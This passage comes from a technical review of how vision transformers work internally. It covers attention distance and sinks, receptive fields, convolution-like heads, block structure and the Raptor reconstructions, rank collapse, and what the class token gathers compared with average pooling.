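A single attention sink can also distort the average. If every patch puts all its weight on the same patch, the head scores 161 pixels when that patch is in a corner and 86 when it is at the centre. Uniform attention scores 116.5, which is between the two, so the score alone doesn't show whether a head averages the whole image or reads a single patch. The local head in the example above would rise from about 13 to 87 pixels if half its weight went to a corner patch. When the class token is the sink, the error comes from the rescaling instead. A head that gives the class token 95% of its weight and spreads the rest evenly still scores 116.5 pixels, although it moves little information between patches.

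Santiago Toledo and Martínez therefore also report the entropy of the attention weights. Divided by $\ln N$, it is 0 when all the weight falls on one patch and 1 when the weight is uniform. This measure can reveal a sink among the patches but not a class-token sink, because they rescale the weights before computing it. It also ignores the value vectors. "Global" in the results above therefore means that the weights fall far away on average, which does not establish that the head gathers information from the whole image.

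### Effective receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can influence it. After $L$ convolutional layers with filters 3 pixels wide, moved one pixel at a time, it is $2L+1$ pixels wide. In a ViT it is the whole image after one block, so the more useful quantity is how strongly each pixel influences the unit. Raghu and colleagues measured this effective receptive field with gradients:

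$$R_\ell(u) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{c=1}^{D}\left|\frac{\partial z_{\ell,c}}{\partial x_u}\right|$$

Here $z_{\ell,c}$ is the $c$-th number in the central token after layer $\ell$, and $x_u$ is an input pixel. The gradient passes through the value vectors, the MLPs and all earlier layers, which attention distance leaves out. But it describes the response to a very small change, so it can miss a dependence that appears only when a whole patch is hidden.

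Averaged over 32 images, the receptive fields of a ResNet-50 were small and grew gradually with depth. Those of the ViTs were larger in the lower layers and became much more global about halfway through, though the central patch still had by far the strongest influence. This is because the residual stream carries each patch's own content forward. When Raghu and colleagues took the output of the later attention layers before it joined the stream, the central patch no longer dominated. Late attention brings in information from across the image, but adds it to a token that still depends mostly on its own patch.

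Early layers can depend mainly on nearby pixels even though their attention covers the whole image. *VisionHOPE* (2026) averaged receptive fields over the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. After the second block, the field of DeiT-S, a small supervised ViT, was concentrated around the centre. The widening of receptive fields in later layers seems to be learned. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) trained ViTs on retinal waves, patterns of spontaneous activity in the developing eye. Receptive fields grew from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed about the same size in untrained ones.

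### How local heads depend on training

Raghu and colleagues found that ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 developed no local heads in their lowest layers when trained on ImageNet alone, without pretraining on JFT-300M (Google's collection of some 300 million labelled images). These models were also much less accurate. Dosovitskiy and colleagues reported that ViT-L/16 reached 87.12% on ImageNet after pretraining on JFT-300M and 76.53% without it, slightly below the 77.91% of the smaller ViT-B/16 trained on the same ImageNet data.

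Raghu and colleagues suggest that using local information early is important for strong performance. The comparison can't establish this, because more training data changes much else in a network besides its attention distances. Their ViT-B/32 developed local heads on ImageNet alone, and they describe its accuracy as similar with and without JFT-300M, which would fit their suggestion. But Dosovitskiy and colleagues report 80.73% with JFT-300M and 73.38% without it for a ViT-B/32, so a large gap can remain when local heads are present.

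Local heads can also form on a small dataset. Santiago Toledo and Martínez trained a ViT with 2.4 million parameters on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs, and varied only the training recipe. How local the heads became depended on CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. On their scale, where uniform attention would score about 0.42, the most local head scored at most 0.024 in every run with CutMix and at least 0.210 in every run without it. They suggest that CutMix favours local attention because the network has to classify from part of an image.

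The heads with the lowest scores attend mostly to the query patch itself rather than to its neighbours. Adjacent patches on the 8 by 8 grid are 0.10 apart, so the head with the lowest reported score, 0.008, must keep at least 92% of its patch-to-patch weight on the query patch. Unlike a convolution, such a head mixes very little information between patches.

The order of local and global layers depends on training too. Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026), in *Growing to See*, trained MAE and DINOv3 models that began with four layers and grew to 24 by repeatedly copying four layers at a time. The grown MAE alternated between global and more local attention in step with these four-layer additions, and the pattern persisted through long training at full depth. In the grown DINOv3, the change from local to global came earlier than in the same network trained at full depth throughout.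 Neither lost quality: accuracy with a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 60.3% to 63.6% for MAE and from 83.4% to 83.7% for DINOv3. A steady widening of attention with depth is evidently not a requirement for good features. (The training objective also affects attention range, with contrastive training favouring longer distances than masked training.)

### Heads that compute a convolution

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that an attention layer can reproduce a convolution exactly, at least in the limit. A convolution with a $K \times K$ filter takes the vectors at $K^2$ fixed offsets from each position, multiplies each by its own matrix, and adds the results. In the construction, each offset gets one head. Head $h$ ignores content and scores a position at offset $\boldsymbol\delta$ from the query by its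 distance from a target offset $\boldsymbol\Delta_h$:

$$-\alpha\lVert\boldsymbol\delta-\boldsymbol\Delta_h\rVert^2 = -\alpha\big(\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert^2 - 2\,\boldsymbol\Delta_h\cdot\boldsymbol\delta\big) - \alpha\lVert\boldsymbol\Delta_h\rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every position, so the softmax cancels it. The rest is a dot product between a vector belonging to the head and the three numbers $(\lVert\boldsymbol\delta\rVert^2, \delta_1, \delta_2)$. As $\alpha$ grows, all the weight moves to the target. At $\alpha = 10$, a position next to the target already receives less than 0.005% of it. Each head then copies the vector at one offset, and its value and output matrices together do the work of the filter's matrix for that offset:

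$$\mathbf{o}_i = \sum_{h=1}^{K^2} W_h\,\mathbf{x}_{i+\boldsymbol\Delta_h} + \mathbf{b}$$

Cordonnier and colleagues' theorem on expressing a convolution with self-attention requires $K^2$ heads for a $K$ by $K$ filter, or nine for a 3 by 3 filter. Attention scores must depend on relative position through an encoding of at least three numbers, and the convolution can have no more output channels than one head has dimensions. ViT-B's 12 heads are enough for a 3 by 3 filter, but each has only 64 dimensions, while the model's tokens have 768. ViT-B also uses absolute position embeddings rather than the relative encoding that the theorem assumes. Cordonnier and colleagues also proved that the heads need not focus perfectly, since blurred attention patterns are sufficient if some linear combination of them isolates each offset.

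To see whether training finds this solution, they trained networks with six attention layers of nine heads each on CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs. With the three-number encoding above, the heads spread out into a grid around the query position, staying close to it in the first two layers and reaching further in the later ones. The setup makes this pattern likely, since each head can attend only to a single round spot, and the spots start near the query. The network matched a ResNet-18 at 93.8% accuracy.

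A network that learned its own relative position encoding, still without using content, is better evidence. It reached 91.8% accuracy. Some heads in the first two layers, and partly in the third, attended to single positions, while others attended to long-range or symmetrical patterns. When attention scores could also depend on content, as in an ordinary ViT, only some heads in the second and third layers kept to fixed offsets, and accuracy fell to 87.1%. Trained heads can therefore closely resemble the construction, but only a minority did when content could also affect their scores, and these networks processed tiny images almost pixel by pixel.

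Later work used the construction as a starting point for training. *ConViT* (2021) initialises most of its attention layers as approximate convolutions, typically ten of them, followed by two ordinary layers. *Transformed CNNs* (2021) converts the layers of a trained convolutional network into attention layers.

### Adding a preference for nearby patches

If large ViTs need a lot of data to learn local attention, building in a preference for it should help most when data are scarce. Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, add a Gaussian bump around the query patch to the attention scores:

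$$\frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{D_h}} + \beta_i\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\Delta r)^2}{2\sigma_{i,1}^2}-\frac{(\Delta s)^2}{2\sigma_{i,2}^2}\right)$$

$\Delta r$ and $\Delta s$ are the row and column differences between patches $i$ and $j$. The network computes the strength $\beta_i$ and the widths $\sigma_{i,1}$ and $\sigma_{i,2}$ from the query, so the preference can be stronger for some patches than for others.

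For a ViT-Base trained on ImageNet, this change alone raised accuracy from 81.0% to 82.0%. On ADE20K, a segmentation benchmark, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 28.4% to 30.3%, with the ViT frozen and only a small classifier trained on its patch tokens. Hajimiri and colleagues also added a parameter-free attention step before the classifier, so that the training signal reaches the final patch tokens directly. With both changes, accuracy rose to 82.3% and overlap to 32.6%.

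On mini-ImageNet, with only 50,000 training images, the two changes raised accuracy from 79.9% to 84.9%, a much larger gain than on the full dataset. This fits the prediction, although Hajimiri and colleagues did not test the Gaussian term alone on this dataset. Fixing the Gaussian's width for all patches lowered accuracy by about two points. The method improved Swin only slightly and did not improve GCViT. Both designs already restrict attention to small windows.

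The Gaussian term also supplies position information. Training without position embeddings lowered the ImageNet accuracy of the ordinary ViT-Base by 1.6 points and that of the modified one by only 0.1.

### Short-range heads over many layers

Information that moves one patch per block can travel 12 patches in a 12-block network, almost the full width of the grid. A head with a short attention distance can therefore contribute to long-range effects. Yang, Liu and Nie (2026), in *Beyond Head Importance*, tested this in video transformers, whose tokens attend across frames as well as within them. They ran 3,000 trials on each of four models with 384 heads. In each trial they replaced the outputs of a random quarter of the heads with their averages, retrained a linear classifier on the result, and recorded the drop in accuracy. A head's importance is the average drop over the trials in which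 its output was replaced.

In V-JEPA, a model trained to predict the features of hidden parts of a video, heads with shorter attention distances tended to be more important, though the relationship was modest. Scoring heads individually underestimated the combined effect of short-range heads. Removing a set of them reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of heads with the highest individual scores. When Yang and colleagues perturbed tokens and measured the response far away, sets of short-range heads also supported stronger responses than sets of long-range heads. Replacing the removed heads with fixed attention patterns recovered some of the lost accuracy, so part of what the heads contribute does not depend on the video's content.

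In vision transformers with rotary position embeddings, Mannes and colleagues compared the heads that rebuild lost position information with the heads that mainly carry it forward. The top rebuilding heads attended nearer than the carrying heads, by 0.87 patches in DINOv3 ViT-B and by 0.05 to 0.64 patches in three supervised models. Each group contained only one or two heads, so the result indicates the direction of the difference but gives little information about its size.

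## How representations change from the first layer to the last

ViT-B adds to each token's residual stream 24 times between input and output, and nothing in the architecture requires these additions to fall into stages. To see whether they do, researchers take a token's vector after one block, compare it with the same token's vector after another, and average the cosine similarity over many images. Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, did this for every pair of blocks in a range of models. The resulting matrices all had bright squares along the diagonal, each marking a run of consecutive blocks with similar outputs. Papers call this pattern block structure, and Jacobs and colleagues call each run a phase. (With CKA, Raghu and colleagues had found ViT layers fairly uniformly similar.)

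### Phases in the similarity matrix

To locate the phases, Jacobs and colleagues fix their number $k$ and choose the boundaries that maximise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{k}\frac{1}{n_t^2}\sum_{p,q\,\in\,\text{phase } t} S_{pq}$$

where $S_{pq}$ is the similarity between the outputs of blocks $p$ and $q$, and $n_t$ is the number of blocks in phase $t$. Each term is the average similarity within one phase. For DINOv2 ViT-B, two phases cover blocks 1–7 and 8–12. With three, the second phase splits after block 10, and with four, the first also splits after block 4. The method returns $k$ phases for any matrix, including one with no visible squares.

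Blocks can have similar outputs even when they compute different updates. Suppose two blocks receive the same vector, and each adds an update one tenth as long, at right angles to the vector and to the other update. Their outputs have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although their updates have a cosine similarity of 0. The residual stream carries most of the vector through unchanged, which is enough to make the outputs of neighbouring blocks similar.

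CKA has the same weakness. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) points out that two layers can have a high CKA score while encoding different features. A few images can also produce the squares. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) studied very deep or wide networks. They traced the high CKA within a square to one dominant direction of variation that the layers share, and linked that direction to a small number of dominant images.

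### Rewriting twelve blocks as two

Jacobs and colleagues therefore tested function directly. Their block-recurrent hypothesis holds that a trained ViT can be rewritten with a few distinct blocks $B_1, \dots, B_k$, each applied several times in a row:

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell \approx \big(B_k^{(n_k)}\circ\dots\circ B_1^{(n_1)}\big)(\mathbf{z}_0), \qquad \sum_j n_j = \ell$$

This has to hold at every depth $\ell$, so matching only the final output is not enough. The rewritten network applies as many blocks as the original, so it has fewer parameters but needs as much computation.

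The hypothesis was tested on DINOv2 ViT-B by training substitutes called Raptor. The smallest applies one block seven times and a second block five times. Each block is first trained separately on its own phase. In teacher forcing, the block receives DINOv2's true state at one depth and predicts the next. In autoregressive training, it receives its own last prediction, so it learns from inputs that contain its accumulated errors. This first stage moves from a mixture of the two methods to purely autoregressive training, and a second stage joins the blocks and trains them together. With three blocks, teacher forcing alone gave 3.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and adding the autoregressive loss raised this to 72.7%. Joint training later raised accuracy further, from 76.7% to 82.4%.

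The table compares linear probes on the frozen networks for classification, segmentation (ADE20K) and depth estimation (NYUv2).

| Network | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap | NYUv2 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raptor, 2 blocks | 81.2% | 39.6% | 0.648 |
| Raptor, 3 blocks | 83.0% | 43.0% | 0.618 |
| Raptor, 4 blocks | 83.2% | 43.6% | 0.607 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 80.9% | 44.6% | 0.600 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 84.5% | 47.5% | 0.578 |

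In *Block Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues report that a two-block Raptor recovers 96% of DINOv2's accuracy (the conference abstract gives an older figure of 94%). This is the ratio of the two models' probe accuracies, 81.2 and 84.5, and does not measure how much of DINOv2's computation Raptor reproduces. ViT-S also reaches 96%, without being trained to imitate ViT-B's layers. The cosine similarity between Raptor's and DINOv2's activations is better evidence, and it is mostly above 0.7 through the layers. Raptor does worse on dense tasks, where even the four-block version falls short of ViT-S, so the repeated blocks evidently lose some of the detail in the patch tokens.

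Raptor's blocks also vary between repetitions, because a small added network uses the layer number to rescale each block's attention output, MLP output and final output. This raised accuracy by 2.5 points in the three-block version.

### Whether the original network repeats itself

Raptor uses repeated blocks to approximate DINOv2's representations across layers. To test whether DINOv2's own blocks are interchangeable, Jacobs and colleagues overwrote one to three of them with copies of others. Copies from the same phase preserved accuracy, while copies from another phase made the model collapse. This is the most direct evidence that blocks in the same phase share a function, because it comes from intervening on the original network. But those blocks are also closer together in depth, which may partly explain the result.

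Jacobs and colleagues trained small ViTs on CIFAR-100 to see where the structure comes from. Stochastic depth, a training method that skips blocks at random, made the layers more alike and Raptor's reconstructions more accurate, plausibly because a network that has to work with blocks missing learns interchangeable blocks. However, Raptor reconstructed untrained ViTs better than trained ones, so accurate reconstruction doesn't by itself show that training produced a repeated computation. The group concludes that the structure is partly built into the residual architecture and partly learned.

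Tomar, Aasan and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Smaller Transformer in Your Transformer* that recurrence is too specific an explanation, because different blocks taking small steps in a residual network would produce the same squares. Instead of repeating a block, they replaced each phase with one newly trained layer, applied once. With DINOv2 ViT-B divided into six phases, this reached 84.2% on ImageNet, against 84.0% for a six-block Raptor and 84.6% for the original, at half the original's computation. Repetition is therefore unnecessary for classification when phases average two blocks. It may matter more for longer phases, since five-layer versions scored 82.4% without repetition and 83.4% with it, though the gap was at most 0.3 points on DINOv3 and DeiT-III. Repetition also helped on ADE20K, where the six-layer versions scored 42.9% without it and 44.2% with it, compared with 47.3% for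 the original.

In the late layers of the self-supervised models, Tomar and colleagues found updates longer than the residual stream vector they were added to. Cosine similarity can stay high after such an update only if the update points in largely the same direction as the vector.

### How each type of token moves

Jacobs and colleagues also followed the tokens of the original DINOv2 ViT-giant from block to block. Token vectors lengthen with depth (63-fold for the patch tokens of DINOv3 ViT-B, according to Tomar and colleagues), so they looked only at directions. Their measure of speed is the angle by which a token turns in one block:

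$$s_\ell = \arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{x}_{\ell+1}\cdot\mathbf{x}_\ell}{\lVert\mathbf{x}_{\ell+1}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{x}_\ell\rVert}\right)$$

From layer to layer, the representations of register tokens change direction slowly and steadily, and those of patch tokens somewhat faster. The class token's representation changes direction most sharply near the last layer. These speeds tend to change abruptly at the phase boundaries, which were identified from similarity alone.

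Late in the network, the patch tokens increasingly move together. The cosine similarity between each patch's change in direction and the average change over all patches rises sharply. The changes also become low-rank, meaning a few directions account for most of them. Jacobs and colleagues measure this with the stable rank, $\lVert U\rVert_F^2/\lVert U\rVert_2^2$, where each row of $U$ is one token's change. The stable rank equals 1 if all tokens move along the same line. In the final phase it falls to about six, in a space of 1,536 dimensions.

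They interpret these paths as convergence towards stable directions, partly because a token nudged off course turns back towards its original path. Vector growth alone would produce some of this effect, because a nudge that stayed unchanged in the residual stream would tilt the token less as the rest of the vector lengthened. Growth should also make a nudge of fixed size matter less the later it is applied. This was true for patch tokens, but the class token became more sensitive to late nudges, which vector growth cannot explain.

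### Why attention makes tokens alike

Attention replaces each token with a weighted average of value vectors, and these averages differ less from one another than the value vectors do. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) proved in *Attention is not all you need* that without residual connections and MLPs, the tokens converge extremely quickly to the same vector. This is called rank collapse because the matrix of tokens, with one row per token, approaches rank one.

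For the proof, they write the tokens as $X = \mathbf{1}\mathbf{x}^\top + R$, a common vector plus each token's deviation from it. The attention scores then reduce to

$$\frac{R\,W_{QK}R^\top}{\sqrt{D_h}} + \mathbf{1}\mathbf{r}^\top$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the query and key matrices. The second term gives every token the same scores, so tokens can attend differently only through the first, which contains $R$ twice. When the deviations are small, all tokens use almost the same weights and receive almost the same average. The deviations enter once more through the values, which gives a cubic bound for one attention layer:

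$$\lVert R'\rVert \le c\,\lVert R\rVert^3$$

The constant $c$ depends on the weights. With $c = 1$, a deviation of 0.5 shrinks to at most 0.125, then 0.002, then less than 0.00000001. The bound guarantees collapse only when the weights and deviations are small enough, but Dong and colleagues also observed it outside those conditions. Restricting attention to nearby tokens slows the collapse but does not prevent it, according to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025).

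Residual connections counter the collapse by letting information skip layers. A network with $L$ attention layers of $H$ heads then becomes a sum over paths, with $\binom{L}{l}H^l$ paths passing through exactly $l$ heads. The path with $l=0$ carries the input through unchanged, which preserves the differences between tokens. MLPs can also slow the collapse, because they are nonlinear and can enlarge small differences. When Dong and colleagues removed the residual connections from three trained language models, the tokens collapsed rapidly in all of them. The MLPs seemed not to help, but they were receiving inputs unlike any in training.

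The proof for residual connections shows only that some weights avoid collapse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved that softmax attention always acts as a low-pass filter, suppressing the differences between tokens relative to their average, and expected ViTs to lose expressiveness with depth. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, showed that the outcome depends on the weights. They analysed a simplified layer, $X + AXW$, where the attention matrix $A$ and the combined value and output matrix $W$ are the same at every depth. If $a$ is an eigenvalue of $A$ and $h$ is an eigenvalue of $W$, the layer multiplies the corresponding component by $1+ah$. The pattern in which all tokens are equal has $a=1$, the largest possible value, so it grows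 fastest when $h$ is positive. When $h=-0.5$, this pattern halves at every layer while a pattern with $a=0$ keeps its size, so differences between tokens survive.

In four ViTs trained on ImageNet, Dovonon and colleagues found that tokens became more alike with depth. The rank of the token representations stayed fairly high in the 12-block models and fell further in the deeper ones. In a small ViT trained on CIFAR, tokens became less alike. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) describes the usual result in trained transformers as partial collapse, in which many but not all tokens line up with each other. Some collapse may be useful. In *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026), attention heads designed to smooth tokens could collapse them into arrangements that helped the task.

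### Cliff, plateau and climb

*Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) measures how similar an image's patch tokens are to each other at each depth in ViT-S/16, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16. The paper describes three phases: similarity drops when the position embeddings are added (the "cliff"), stays low for many blocks (the "plateau"), and rises in the last few (the "climb"). In ViT-B, the average cosine similarity between two patches drops from 0.54 to 0.21 at the cliff. It rises briefly after the first block, but otherwise stays near 0.21 until the ninth block, where it is 0.25, and then increases to 0.69 after the twelfth.

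Krishna Kumar bases the pattern on a corrected score that first subtracts the image's average patch token. This score climbs late in only one of the three models, ViT-L, where it reaches 0.11. ViT-B's score falls from 0.012 to 0.005 over the last three blocks, and ViT-S's falls from 0.084 after the seventh block to 0.012 at the end. The corrected score also measures little besides differences in vector length. After the subtraction, the 196 vectors sum to zero, so if they are equally long, their average pairwise similarity must be $-1/195$, or about $-0.005$, whatever they contain. The plateau values of about $-0.004$ are very close to this number, and higher scores can arise only from unequal lengths, such as a few very long tokens. The uncorrected climb is easier to interpret. It shows that patches gain a large common component late in the network, as they would if late updates pushed them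 all in the same direction.

Over the same layers, patch tokens lose much of their original content, at least in a form that a linear decoder can read. A decoder that reconstructed ViT-B's initial patch vectors from the matching tokens scored 0.79 out of 1 after the first block and 0.05 after the last. Giving the decoder all the tokens at once raised the score by at most 0.03 in any of the three models, so little of the missing content had moved to other patches in a linearly readable form.

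Krishna Kumar's main claim is that better models make the class token less central. To measure centrality, the study averages attention over heads and uses the weights as the step probabilities of a random walk between tokens. Centrality is the long-run share of time the walk spends on the class token. The table also gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the final class token and the paper's measure of how unevenly the class averages are spread (lower is better).

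| Model | Centrality, first block | Centrality, last block | Probe accuracy | Unevenness of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 0.458 | 0.018 | 78.8% | 3.42 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.502 | 0.004 | 84.2% | 1.68 |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.373 | 0.010 | 85.5% | 4.17 |

In ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L, the class token becomes less central with depth while probe accuracy rises. Across the three models, a less central class token goes with more evenly spread classes but not with higher accuracy. ViT-B has the least central token and the most evenly spread classes, but ViT-L is more accurate. The ranking by class spread is also inconsistent, since a second set of measurements in the paper puts ViT-S last instead of ViT-L.

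If centrality were shared equally among the 197 tokens, each would have 0.005, so the class token in ViT-B ends up about as central as an average patch. Krishna Kumar concludes that the network bypasses the class token in favour of a consensus among patches. But centrality depends on how much other tokens attend to the class token, and a token can gather information from the whole image even if no other token attends to it. The study used three frozen models and did not intervene on the class token, so it cannot show that lower centrality improves anything. Krishna Kumar describes its claims as correlational.

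## What the class token gathers, and when

Krishna Kumar's centrality scores do not measure what the class token contains. The token starts out the same for every image, so before the first block it holds no information about the image. Its queries in the first block are also the same for every image, and its attention weights differ between images only because the patches have different keys. After that block, the token holds a weighted average of patch contents, so its later queries can depend on the image.

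Information can also flow from the class token back to the patches. In each head, patch token $i$ receives

$$ \mathbf{o}_i = A_{i,\text{cls}}\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{j\neq\text{cls}} A_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

The first term is the write-back, which passes what the class token has collected so far to a patch. A standard ViT allows reading and write-back in every block.

### When the class token changes

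Raghu and colleagues compared the length of each token's vector with the length of the update that each layer adds to it. In the first half of a ViT-B/16, the updates to the class token are relatively short and those to the patch tokens are relatively long. In the second half this reverses, and the class token changes quickly, mostly through the MLPs. This ratio measures how much a token changes, but not whether the change affects the output.

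Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, tested the effect on the output in three OpenCLIP models. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so CLIP's image vector is a sum of contributions to the class token. Leaving out layer normalisation,

$$M(I) = P\,\mathbf{z}^0_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell} P\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell}_{\text{cls}} + \sum_{\ell} P\,\mathbf{m}^{\ell}_{\text{cls}}$$

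where $\mathbf{a}^\ell_{\text{cls}}$ and $\mathbf{m}^\ell_{\text{cls}}$ are what the attention layer and the MLP of block $\ell$ add to the class token, and $P$ is the final projection. They replaced chosen terms with their averages over the ImageNet validation images, which removes everything that varies from image to image. Doing this to all attention layers except the last four barely changed accuracy, while including those four reduced it drastically. Doing it to every MLP cost only 1 to 3 points (from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14).

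The experiment measures only direct effects. Early layers and MLPs still influenced the input to the late attention layers, so they may be essential for preparing it. The small effect of the MLPs is also compatible with the long MLP updates that Raghu and colleagues saw in other models, because replacing an update with its average changes nothing if the update is the same for every image.

To find out what the late heads add, Gandelsman and colleagues collected each head's outputs over many images. For each head, they searched a large pool of text descriptions for the one whose direction in CLIP's shared image-text space explained the most variance in the outputs. They then removed that direction and repeated the search. In ViT-L/14, some heads yielded consistent sets of descriptions, such as colours, shapes, numbers of objects or geographical locations. On Waterbirds, a dataset in which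 the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, removing heads tied to that clue raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 48% to 73%.

### Where class information appears first

The classifier of a supervised ViT is a matrix $E$ with one row per class, and it normally reads only the final class token. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, applied it to every token in every block. For a token $\mathbf{x}$ they ranked the classes by their scores in $E\mathbf{x}$ and computed

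$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{rank of the correct class}}{\text{number of classes}}$$

counting the top rank as 0, so that $r=1$ means the correct class came first. This works like a linear probe whose weights are fixed in advance. A high score means that the information is already in the form the classifier uses, while a low score may only mean that it is in another form.

In all seven supervised models tested, the average score rose from block to block for both class and patch tokens. Patches showing the labelled object reached high scores in earlier blocks than background patches, but both scored high in the deeper blocks. In the last block of ViT-B/16, the correct class ranked first for 67% of patch tokens, although training never applies the classifier to them. This result depends partly on information from other patches. In ViT-B/32, deleting the object patches from the input lowered the share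 of background patches with the correct class ranked first from 56% to 39%, and deleting the background patches lowered the share for object patches from 72% to 45%.

Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, used trained probes instead. At each layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, they compared how well ImageNet classes could be read from the class token and from the average of the ordinary patch tokens. The average left out high-norm tokens and others that can take over their role. The class token did worse than the average in the middle layers and better only in the last ones. The comparison favours the patches, since their average pools information from some 250 places, and a single patch might well do worse than the class token. Still, it shows that halfway through the network, the class token lacks class information that a plain average of the patches already contains.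 Raghu and colleagues found something similar in a ViT-B/32, where the average of all tokens kept up with the class token until the last several layers and then stopped improving.

In *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022) tested how much information the class token can gather in the last block alone. They ran the patches of a ViT-B/16 through the first 11 blocks without a class token, then inserted one, identical for every image, before the twelfth. The network still classified 78.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 84.2% normally. They conclude that the class token gathers global information mostly in the last layer. The experiment shows that one block can gather most of the information needed for classification, but the intact network may still begin gathering it earlier. The 5.6-point drop suggests that exchanges between the class token and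 the patches in earlier blocks contribute something.

The MLPs also seem to prepare the patches for this last reading. Vilas and colleagues measured how often a layer's output favours the same class as the residual stream after that layer. In the 12-block models with a class token, agreement with the MLP was highest in block 11, and agreement with attention was highest in block 12. Block 11 contains the last MLP that can change the patch tokens before the class token reads them in block 12. In a ViT-B/16 whose classifier reads the average of the patch tokens, agreement was highest for the MLP of the last block.

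### Whether the patches need the class token

Vilas and colleagues tested whether the class token in ViT-B/32 passes useful information back to the patches. When they removed attention between different patches, the share of final patch tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, which is about chance for 1,000 classes. When they removed attention between the patches and the class token, the share did not change. In the first test, patches could still exchange information through the class token, but too little came back to raise the share noticeably above chance.

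*FlowCut* (2025), a study of the image encoders in vision-language models, argues that the class token does act as a relay. In early layers, patches attend mainly to their neighbours and the class token, and in deeper layers they attend to the same few tokens as the class token does. *FlowCut* infers that the class token must have passed on information about distant patches. However, the same convergence would occur without a relay if those few tokens attracted attention from everywhere. The cutting experiment is stronger evidence, but it used a supervised classifier, so it can't rule out a relay in the encoders *FlowCut* examined.

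If patches don't need the class token, a network could add it late. Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2021), in *Going deeper with Image Transformers*, argue that this should help, because in a standard ViT the same weights have to both guide attention between patches and summarise the image for the classifier. Their design, CaiT, first processes the patches alone, then adds the class token and runs a few class-attention blocks that update only that token. The compute for attention in these blocks grows linearly with the number of patches instead of quadratically. The table gives ImageNet accuracy for versions of DeiT-Small, a 12-block supervised ViT.

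| Design | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Class token from the start | 79.9% |
| No class token, average of patches | 80.3% |
| Class token added after block 8 | 80.0% |
| Class token added after block 10 | 80.5% |
| 9 ordinary blocks, 3 class-attention blocks | 79.6% |
| 10 ordinary blocks, 2 class-attention blocks | 80.3% |
| 12 ordinary blocks, 2 class-attention blocks | 80.8% |

The differences are small, and the best version has 26 million parameters instead of 22 million. At the same depth of 12 blocks, two class-attention blocks do no better than plain averaging, though they need less computation than the standard design (4.0 billion operations per image versus 4.6 billion). The table contains no evidence that writing back to the patches helps classification.

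### Average pooling and patch location

Average pooling changes what the patch tokens contain. Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs with either a class token or average pooling, then used CKA to compare tokens from the final block with patches of the input image. In the class-token models, interior tokens were most similar to their own input patches, while edge tokens also resembled other edge patches. This link to location was much weaker with average pooling.

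The training signal explains why. With average pooling, the classifier $W$ reads the mean of the $N$ final patch tokens. If $\mathbf{p}$ holds the predicted class probabilities and $\mathbf{y}$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, the gradient of the loss at each final patch token is, leaving out normalisation,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{z}_i} = \frac{1}{N}\,W^\top(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{y})$$

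This gradient is the same for every $i$, so training pushes every patch token towards the image's class, whatever the patch shows. With a class token, the output does not depend on the final patch tokens, so their gradient is zero. Training shapes the patch tokens only through the information that other tokens take from them in earlier layers, so they can remain specific to their positions.

Results from linear probes on single tokens fit this account. In late layers of the average-pooled model, a probe on one token predicted the image's class about as well as a probe on all tokens together, while probes on single patch tokens in the class-token model did poorly. The two models performed about equally well when each was read out the way it was trained.

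Ghiasi and colleagues disagree with Raghu and colleagues about the last layer. They took the classifier of their ViT-B/16, which has a class token, and applied it without retraining to individual patch tokens from the last layer. It was right 75.8% of the time on average and 80.2% at the best position. They conclude that patches keep their spatial information until the last layer, which then works like a learned form of average pooling. The 67% that Vilas and colleagues found also suggests that single patches carry class information. The results may differ partly because Raghu and colleagues mostly studied networks pretrained on JFT-300M and fitted their probes to ten images per class. A token can also hold both its location and the image's class. Because the last block applies the same weights to all tokens, patch tokens may come out resembling the class token as a side effect, even though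 nothing uses them afterwards.

The average-pooled model that Vilas and colleagues studied is harder to reconcile with the probe results. The correct class ranked first for only 52% of its final patch tokens, a smaller share than in the ViT-B/16 with a class token. The shared gradient doesn't require every patch to favour the correct class, since the average can favour it even when many patches don't.

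### Separate weights for class and patch tokens

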